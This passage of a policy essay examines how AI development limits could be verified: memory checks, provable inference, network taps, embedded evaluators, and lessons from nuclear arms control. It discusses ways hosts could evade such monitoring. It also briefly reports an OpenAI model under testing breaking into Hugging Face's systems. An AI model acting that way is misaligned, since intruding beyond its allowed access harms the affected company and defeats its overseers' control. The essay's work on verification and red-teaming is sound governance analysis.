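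Memory-erasure checks are meant to show that a machine holds no hidden model. The inspector fills the machine's memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then asks for some of them back. If the host has kept 1 percent of the memory for something else, 300 random requests have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The machine must also answer quickly, because the host could otherwise store the missing numbers on another server and fetch them when asked. Reading a machine's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 or 2 microseconds.

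Filling a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. Amodo has begun experiments. Unless technicians disconnect the servers from each other, the check depends on a network probe being able to tell from the timing which server's memory held the data, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. The host commits to a particular model, then produces a proof that this model generated a given response. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype developed with researchers from MIT and the Swiss university EPFL. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could be one tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

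The main obstacle is the overhead, which is 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That would be far too much for every response. But if the host had to prove only one response in 10,000, chosen at random afterward, and the overhead is extra computing, the proofs would add less than 1 percent to the host's total computing. They would show which model gave an answer, but not whether other chips in the building were training a new one.

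### The pilots and their builders

Research on AI verification began to come together in 2020 with a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks. According to Amodo, the paper called for using established methods from computer security, hardware and cryptography. AI developers' staff have taken part from the start, but small outside groups are building the equipment for monitoring data centers.

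| Builder | What it is working on | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Overall design with taps and recomputation | Working draft |
| Amodo | Taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips | Pilot under construction |
| Lucid Computing, a startup | Testbed for attacks on verification methods, with Nvidia H100 servers | In operation |
| University researchers, including at Oxford and Rice | Taps and filters that block hidden signals in network traffic | Published designs and a prototype filter |
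| Nvidia | On-chip attestation | On sale, for other purposes |
| Anthropic, with EPFL and MIT | Proofs of which model gave a response | Open-source prototype |

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with a recomputation method called DiFR. Lucid's testbed may prove more informative because a government-funded red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the system, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The description of both projects comes from their builders and includes no results. A single rack holds a few dozen chips at most, so even a complete success would not show whether the methods work on a large data center.

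Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI verification research. The field does not yet have an equivalent of the government agency that coordinated Vela, and Cankaya thinks it also lacks people and a shared idea of what to build. Amodo also wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

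### The statement of July 2026

Employees of AI developers asked the US government to support pacing tools in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026 and reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for a slowdown now.

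A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of safety Saachi Jain, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent, according to thezvi.

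| Company | Signatories on July 28 | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3 percent |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9 percent |

The percentages are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Most employees did not sign, but senior staff were much more likely to.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other developers and the open-source community. Fortune connected the statement's timing to an incident earlier that month, when an OpenAI model undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement understated the danger. But because it asked for little, people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could sign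 it more easily.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The first step in Amodei's September essay is for each developer to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies.

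The case for such access is that tests of finished models come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it.

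Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build up embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. In October it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

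On November 5, METR published an early result, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A limit on the pace of AI development would probably require measuring this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings relied on the removed evidence.

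Readers of the assessment, like an inspector looking at a green light on an information barrier, see a conclusion without the measurements behind it. But the two sides agree in advance on what a barrier will show, while the company under evaluation decided afterward what to remove. The public still has more than the company's word, because METR's staff saw the evidence and can report if the cuts affected their conclusions. METR warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

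In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and proposed principles for legislation. They include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, and "speed limits" to keep AI systems from completely taking over the development of their successors.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

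1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

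The accord brought in xAI, which had been missing in July, and the largest maker of AI chips. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu read the terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The four layers concern how a company manages risk, and none limits how fast it may develop AI, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant even as it sped up development.

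The accord also applies only to American companies. The main step between governments so far is a hotline that the United States and China have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. It would let each government warn the other about an accident, but not check what the other was training.

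## Should AI developers build the tools that would constrain them?

AI developers already help build verification tools, and many of their employees have asked the US government to support more of this work. The weapons laboratories' record can help governments decide how far to rely on developers, but only where the two cases are alike. The cases are most alike in the secrets inspectors would have to protect, while the biggest difference is in what the builders could gain.

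### Where the comparison holds

Both technologies depend on physical inputs that are hard to make. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training an advanced model usually takes thousands of specialized chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the supply chain for the best chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave a few factories, and later check that each one is where its owner says it is.

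Nuclear plants and data centers both have legitimate uses and contain secrets, so inspectors need access that owners are reluctant to give. The governments involved also distrust each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China each see the other as the problem.

The people who know the most about the technology work for the organizations that inspectors would check. AI developers know how a large training run uses chips, power and network cables, much as the laboratories knew what a nuclear test should look like on a seismograph.

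### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting, which doesn't work for model weights. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a plant leaves the plant 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that even researchers who favor controlling chips accept that leaked weights could undermine those controls.

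Nuclear verification also relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers are learning to interpret what goes on inside a model, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

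This is a fair description of models but less so of data centers, whose electricity use and cable signals an inspector can measure. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for checking what chips are doing and least useful for judging whether a model is safe. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes the same gap: arms inspectors usually check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

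AI also changes faster than weapons do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Specialists have spent about 30 years developing trusted equipment for warhead inspections and have not finished. Tools that monitor chips may stay useful longer than tests of what models can do, because chips take years to design.

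Ownership is the main difference between the weapons laboratories and AI developers that bears on who should build the tools. The US government owned and funded the weapons laboratories, so it could give them a new mission when testing stopped. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and one that slows down alone may lose both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a game theory problem in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

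Competition could also give the leading developers a reason to support limits, since a rule that slowed everyone down might protect their lead and save them the cost of the next large training run. The weapons laboratories had little comparable to gain from a test ban, at least until the government offered them stockpile stewardship. A government should therefore watch for bias in developers' advice, both against limits that would hurt them and in favor of limits that would hurt their rivals more.

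### Baker's qualified optimism and later doubts

Baker's study is the most detailed attempt to apply the history of nuclear verification to AI. It concludes with "qualified optimism" that, if governments and companies prepare, the main foreseeable problems will be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators solved. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the study states that its views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

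The argument takes each likely objection to AI verification and looks for something at least as difficult that states have already accepted:

| Likely objection | What states accepted in nuclear arms control | What AI verification would need first |
|---|---|---|
| The locations of data centers are sensitive | The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were | No special preparation |
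| Inspectors could steal data or software | Inspectors worked close to secret centrifuges, missiles and warheads | Secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data |
| Checks would cost too much | States paid for regular inspections of nuclear plants and put up with the interruptions | Affordable hardware, and rules that cover only the largest projects |
| There is no precedent or legal authority | Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all declared plants | A limited first system that governments can extend |

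Baker also finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under those systems. Some weaker systems failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to facilities that inspectors visited, and the program came close to succeeding before Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The negotiators who designed those inspections had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites.

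An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Developers are best placed to build tools for data centers that their owners have declared, but they have no special ability to find secret ones. A government that relied on developers for ideas might neglect the search for secret data centers.

The technical part of Baker's case now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Baker assumed that AI chips would have built-in verification mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Cankaya assumes that rival states will not trust each other's chips, so Cankaya's more recent design relies on simple external devices instead. Baker's preparations are still the right ones, but the most important of them, a secure way to check hardware, does not yet exist at full scale.

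Governments could make faster progress on a limited first system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial for tools that later agreements could adopt. One of its methods checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method still depends on knowing that the reply came from the right chip, which usually means trusting a secret key stored inside it.

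Testing the tools through export controls could also damage their reputation, because the controls are meant partly to keep advanced chips from China. Hatz describes research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials might see a location check the same way if they first encounter it as a means of denying them chips.

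Other skeptics focus on politics. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of arms control agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. START I scored highest with 59, New START scored 57, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although biological weapons can be extremely dangerous. They conclude that strong verification came mainly from political symmetry, meaning both sides had equal reason and ability to demand it. None of the six variables in the score measures symmetry, so this conclusion is an interpretation of the ranking. But it fits the history of the superpower treaties, and it suggests that a good tool will be of little use until both governments want the agreement it would check.

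Baker and the skeptics disagree less than they seem to. Baker claims that AI verification is manageable under certain conditions, and the skeptics mostly show that those conditions do not hold yet. Hatz adds that we can also learn from the differences between nuclear technology and AI, because it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### The case for developers as builders

Designers of verification tools need information that AI developers have, such as how much traffic real AI data centers carry. Developers also know which faults are normal, and this would help designers build a tool that does not report a broken cable as a violation.

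AI developers also have the machines needed to test verification tools at full scale. Amodo's pilot covers a single rack of chips, while a large training run may use tens of thousands of chips in constant communication. A tool that works on one rack could fail on a run that large for reasons a small trial would not reveal.

The final advantage is that developers are more likely to accept a device they helped build. A developer will resist one that might leak its weights or slow its service, and its engineers can say early on what they would allow in the building. In the joint work with Sarov, the Americans trusted the Russian system partly because they had spent years reviewing its plans. The Russians had built it, so they knew it would not expose their secrets.

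The first two advantages, knowledge and machines, are weaker arguments for having developers build the tools than they appear, because outsiders could be given data and access instead. Outside seismologists produced good yield estimates once governments released the yields of past tests. Outside AI researchers start from a better position than those seismologists did, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published the weights and rent chips to run it, while nobody outside a weapons program could obtain a warhead. Developers are therefore most needed for full-scale tests and for deciding what they can safely allow into their buildings.

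Developers tend to argue from responsibility and experience. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that companies compete on safety. He also says the company has supported well-considered regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company's researchers had helped shape the July statement on pacing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He had also talked with the White House about building the tools, so that the government could choose to pace AI development later.

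Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and published a working proof system, which is some evidence that its offer to help is sincere. But a company can sincerely want limits and still be wrong about which ones are necessary. For example, the weapons designers who warned that warheads would become unreliable without tests were probably sincere.

### The case against

A developer could steer the work toward checks it can easily pass. It could do this without falsifying anything, by putting its best engineers on one problem and leaving another alone. Anthropic's FlashProve, for example, can prove which model gave an answer but cannot show whether the company is secretly training a new one. There are good technical reasons to start with the easier problem, and there is no sign that Anthropic had any other motive. But if every developer started there, negotiators might have good tools in a few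 years for checking how companies use their models and none for checking how they train them.

Developers could also declare an inconvenient tool unready. Any new device has faults, and the people who know it best can always list more of them. In 1977 the clearest errors in the laboratory directors' testimony made a test ban look riskier than it was. AI developers would have similar discretion in judging, for example, how many false alarms are too many or how much a tap slows a network. Outsiders could check such claims more easily than senators could check claims about warheads, but only if they could run the tool themselves.

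A third concern is that large developers could gain from the rules. Suppose a verification system costs each company $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 25 percent for one that earns $200 million. A large developer that designed the system would have no strong reason to make it cheaper. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American developers are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

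*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applies this criticism to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies, and an agreement with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

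Much of Karpf's argument is about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply to work for the company. If the evaluators earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

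Treaty inspectors would face the same problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Movement between a laboratory and an inspectorate is not always harmful. Los Alamos has sent experts to the IAEA for decades, and both have benefited. But the IAEA does not inspect weapons work at Los Alamos, so its inspectors have no reason to please a future employer there, whereas an AI evaluator who hoped to work for Anthropic would have a reason to please the company while evaluating it.

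Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not own its shares addresses current conflicts of interest, but not the prospect of a future job at the company. A waiting period before evaluators can join Anthropic might help, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because some good engineers would not accept it.

Amodei concedes part of the criticism. He admits in his essay that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He presents embedded evaluators as a remedy, citing bank supervisors as an example. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

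Amodei and Karpf are closer on this point than Karpf's tone suggests, since Amodei has also asked governments to make embedded evaluation compulsory. They still disagree about who should write the requirement. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own oversight, however good its leaders' intentions. The nuclear record partly supports Karpf, because the laboratories' advice on whether to sign treaties was less reliable than the equipment they built. It gives less support to excluding developers from the engineering.

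### Public funding and rival builders

Project Vela is the best precedent for public funding, because ARPA, which ran it, had no weapons to design and paid universities and companies to work alongside the laboratories. A similar program for AI could pay outside engineers to build verification tools and pay developers only for data and computing time.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that early research can make a later agreement more likely by reducing its cost and easing security concerns. Sandia's early start on the factory-gate monitor shows how this can happen.

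Public funding would achieve less in AI than it did in seismology. In the 1960s the US government controlled everything seismologists needed to study nuclear explosions. Today private companies own most of the largest AI data centers and pay salaries that no agency can match. A public program would have to compete with companies such as Anthropic and Accenture for a small number of experts. It would probably also need a law or contract that guaranteed access to large clusters.

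Governments already have some staff. The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. The nuclear laboratories could also contribute. Sandia National Laboratories has spent decades on seals and tamper-resistant equipment, and in 2025 it published *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Sandia has no AI models to sell, but Chinese officials would have obvious reasons to distrust a sealed box from an American weapons laboratory.

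A government could also have rival builders look for flaws in each other's work. Los Alamos showed that Livermore's idea for a bomb-powered X-ray laser was infeasible, which Livermore might have taken much longer to admit. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Each would have had a strong motive to find the other's mistakes.

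The two companies only nearly agreed, which suggests that such an arrangement is fragile. Los Alamos and Livermore had the same owner, which could order them to review each other's work. AI developers would need either a legal requirement or a shared interest. Two competing American companies might also expose each other's weak tools but still agree that a particular limit was too strict, as the two laboratories often did about test bans. At least one of the competing builders should therefore be a university or public institute that would lose nothing from a strict rule.

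### Joint research between the United States and China

The Joint Verification Experiment shows that rivals can test verification tools together before they trust each other. But the Trilateral Initiative's equipment was never used under any agreement, which is a reason not to expect too much from such work.

Verification may be one of the safer subjects for cooperation between geopolitical rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers the risk that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information. It finds that research on verification mechanisms may be suitable, partly because this research need not involve a country's best models.

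An AI version of the 1988 experiment would need a different design, because there is no explosion for both sides to measure. Each country could set up a small group of chips running an open-weight model, so neither would have to expose a commercial one. The host would run mostly honest workloads and some false ones, after giving the inspector a hash of the full list. The inspector would install taps and report which workloads looked false. Afterward the host would reveal the list, and both sides could count the misses and false alarms.

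The two sides could repeat this experiment many times, and it would probably be cheaper than the one in 1988, when each explosion destroyed its own test site. A later experiment could use the mutually verified data center that the Oxford Martin report proposes, where both countries would trust the computers that do the checking.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24, 2026, and its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Embedded evaluators, cryptographic proofs and network taps are probably examples of these three types, respectively.

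Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry practitioners. Developers would therefore help with the work but not lead it. The paper does not bind either government, but its joint authorship shows that specialists from both countries can at least agree on how to describe the problem.

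Jeffrey Ding, a co-author, had earlier studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, Ding found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI verification is complex and carries the same risk, which is a reason to begin with simple devices.

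A more cautious proposal, the Carnegie Endowment's "AI safety in parallel" (2026), considers binding agreements with real force probably impossible for now and suggests that each country make progress separately. The nuclear history is partly consistent with this approach. American and Soviet scientists spent decades developing their own ways to measure explosions before comparing them in 1988. But separate work could not show either side that the other's method was sound, and it left them disagreeing about yields for years. Parallel research is a reasonable start if both countries plan to compare results.

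Both sides would need to see the design of any shared tool. The joint reviews and random selection that nuclear engineers developed would suit only small devices such as taps, because modern AI chips contain billions of transistors. Openness could also help cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders, or that someone could use the tools to do harm.

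Simmons's work suggests how to limit that risk. His signature methods remained secure after he published them because they relied on secret keys. A tap's circuits and software could likewise be public, while the inspector keeps secret which hashes it will check. This would not work for every method. If a particular pattern of calculations can fool a power meter, publishing the meter's exact detection rules would help a cheat find that pattern.

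### Red teams and independent judges

The faulty missile-counting scheme of 1978 is good evidence for using outside red teams. Experts had considered whether the Soviet Union could forge a message, and they had approved the scheme. Simmons then found its hidden channel by asking what other information a genuine message could carry.

AI verification systems should be easier for red teams to test than warhead equipment, which helps the designers. Visitors to the demonstrations at Los Alamos and Sarov could watch a few deliberate faults but could not spend months trying to defeat the system. Red teams can try thousands of attacks on a group of ordinary chips without touching secret material, and Lucid's testbed follows this approach. The remaining difficulty is scale, because an attack that depends on hiding a small training run among thousands of chips may be impossible to try on a few servers.

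A red team also has to be free to report bad news. If a developer pays for the test and can remove findings from the report, outsiders will learn little from a passing result. Public funding and a prior agreement to publish would help. The team could hold back the details of a serious weakness until engineers had fixed it, but still announce at once that the tool had failed.

Nuclear safeguards offer the clearest example of separating the people who build verification tools from those who judge them. Los Alamos builds counters, and the IAEA decides whether they are good enough to use. JASON gave the Senate similarly independent advice on warheads in 2010.

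Existing rules require AI companies to report on themselves, but few independent judges have comparable access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that developers should not be the only ones holding the records of what their models did.

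Who should judge depends on the agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases in agreements between two countries, while international institutions did the inspecting almost half the time in agreements among many countries. An agreement between the United States and China would probably leave the judging to the two governments, which would need their own experts to avoid depending on the companies. A wider treaty could set up a neutral inspectorate, whose findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

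The judges would also have to decide how well a tool must perform to pass, and they should do so before anyone tests it. In 1988 the White House declared CORRTEX a success on the day of the second explosion, before experts had compared the data. An AI trial could avoid this if both sides first agreed on a standard, such as catching 95 percent of the false workloads with a set limit on false alarms. Developers could advise on what is achievable, but a developer that helped build the tool should not vote on whether it passes.
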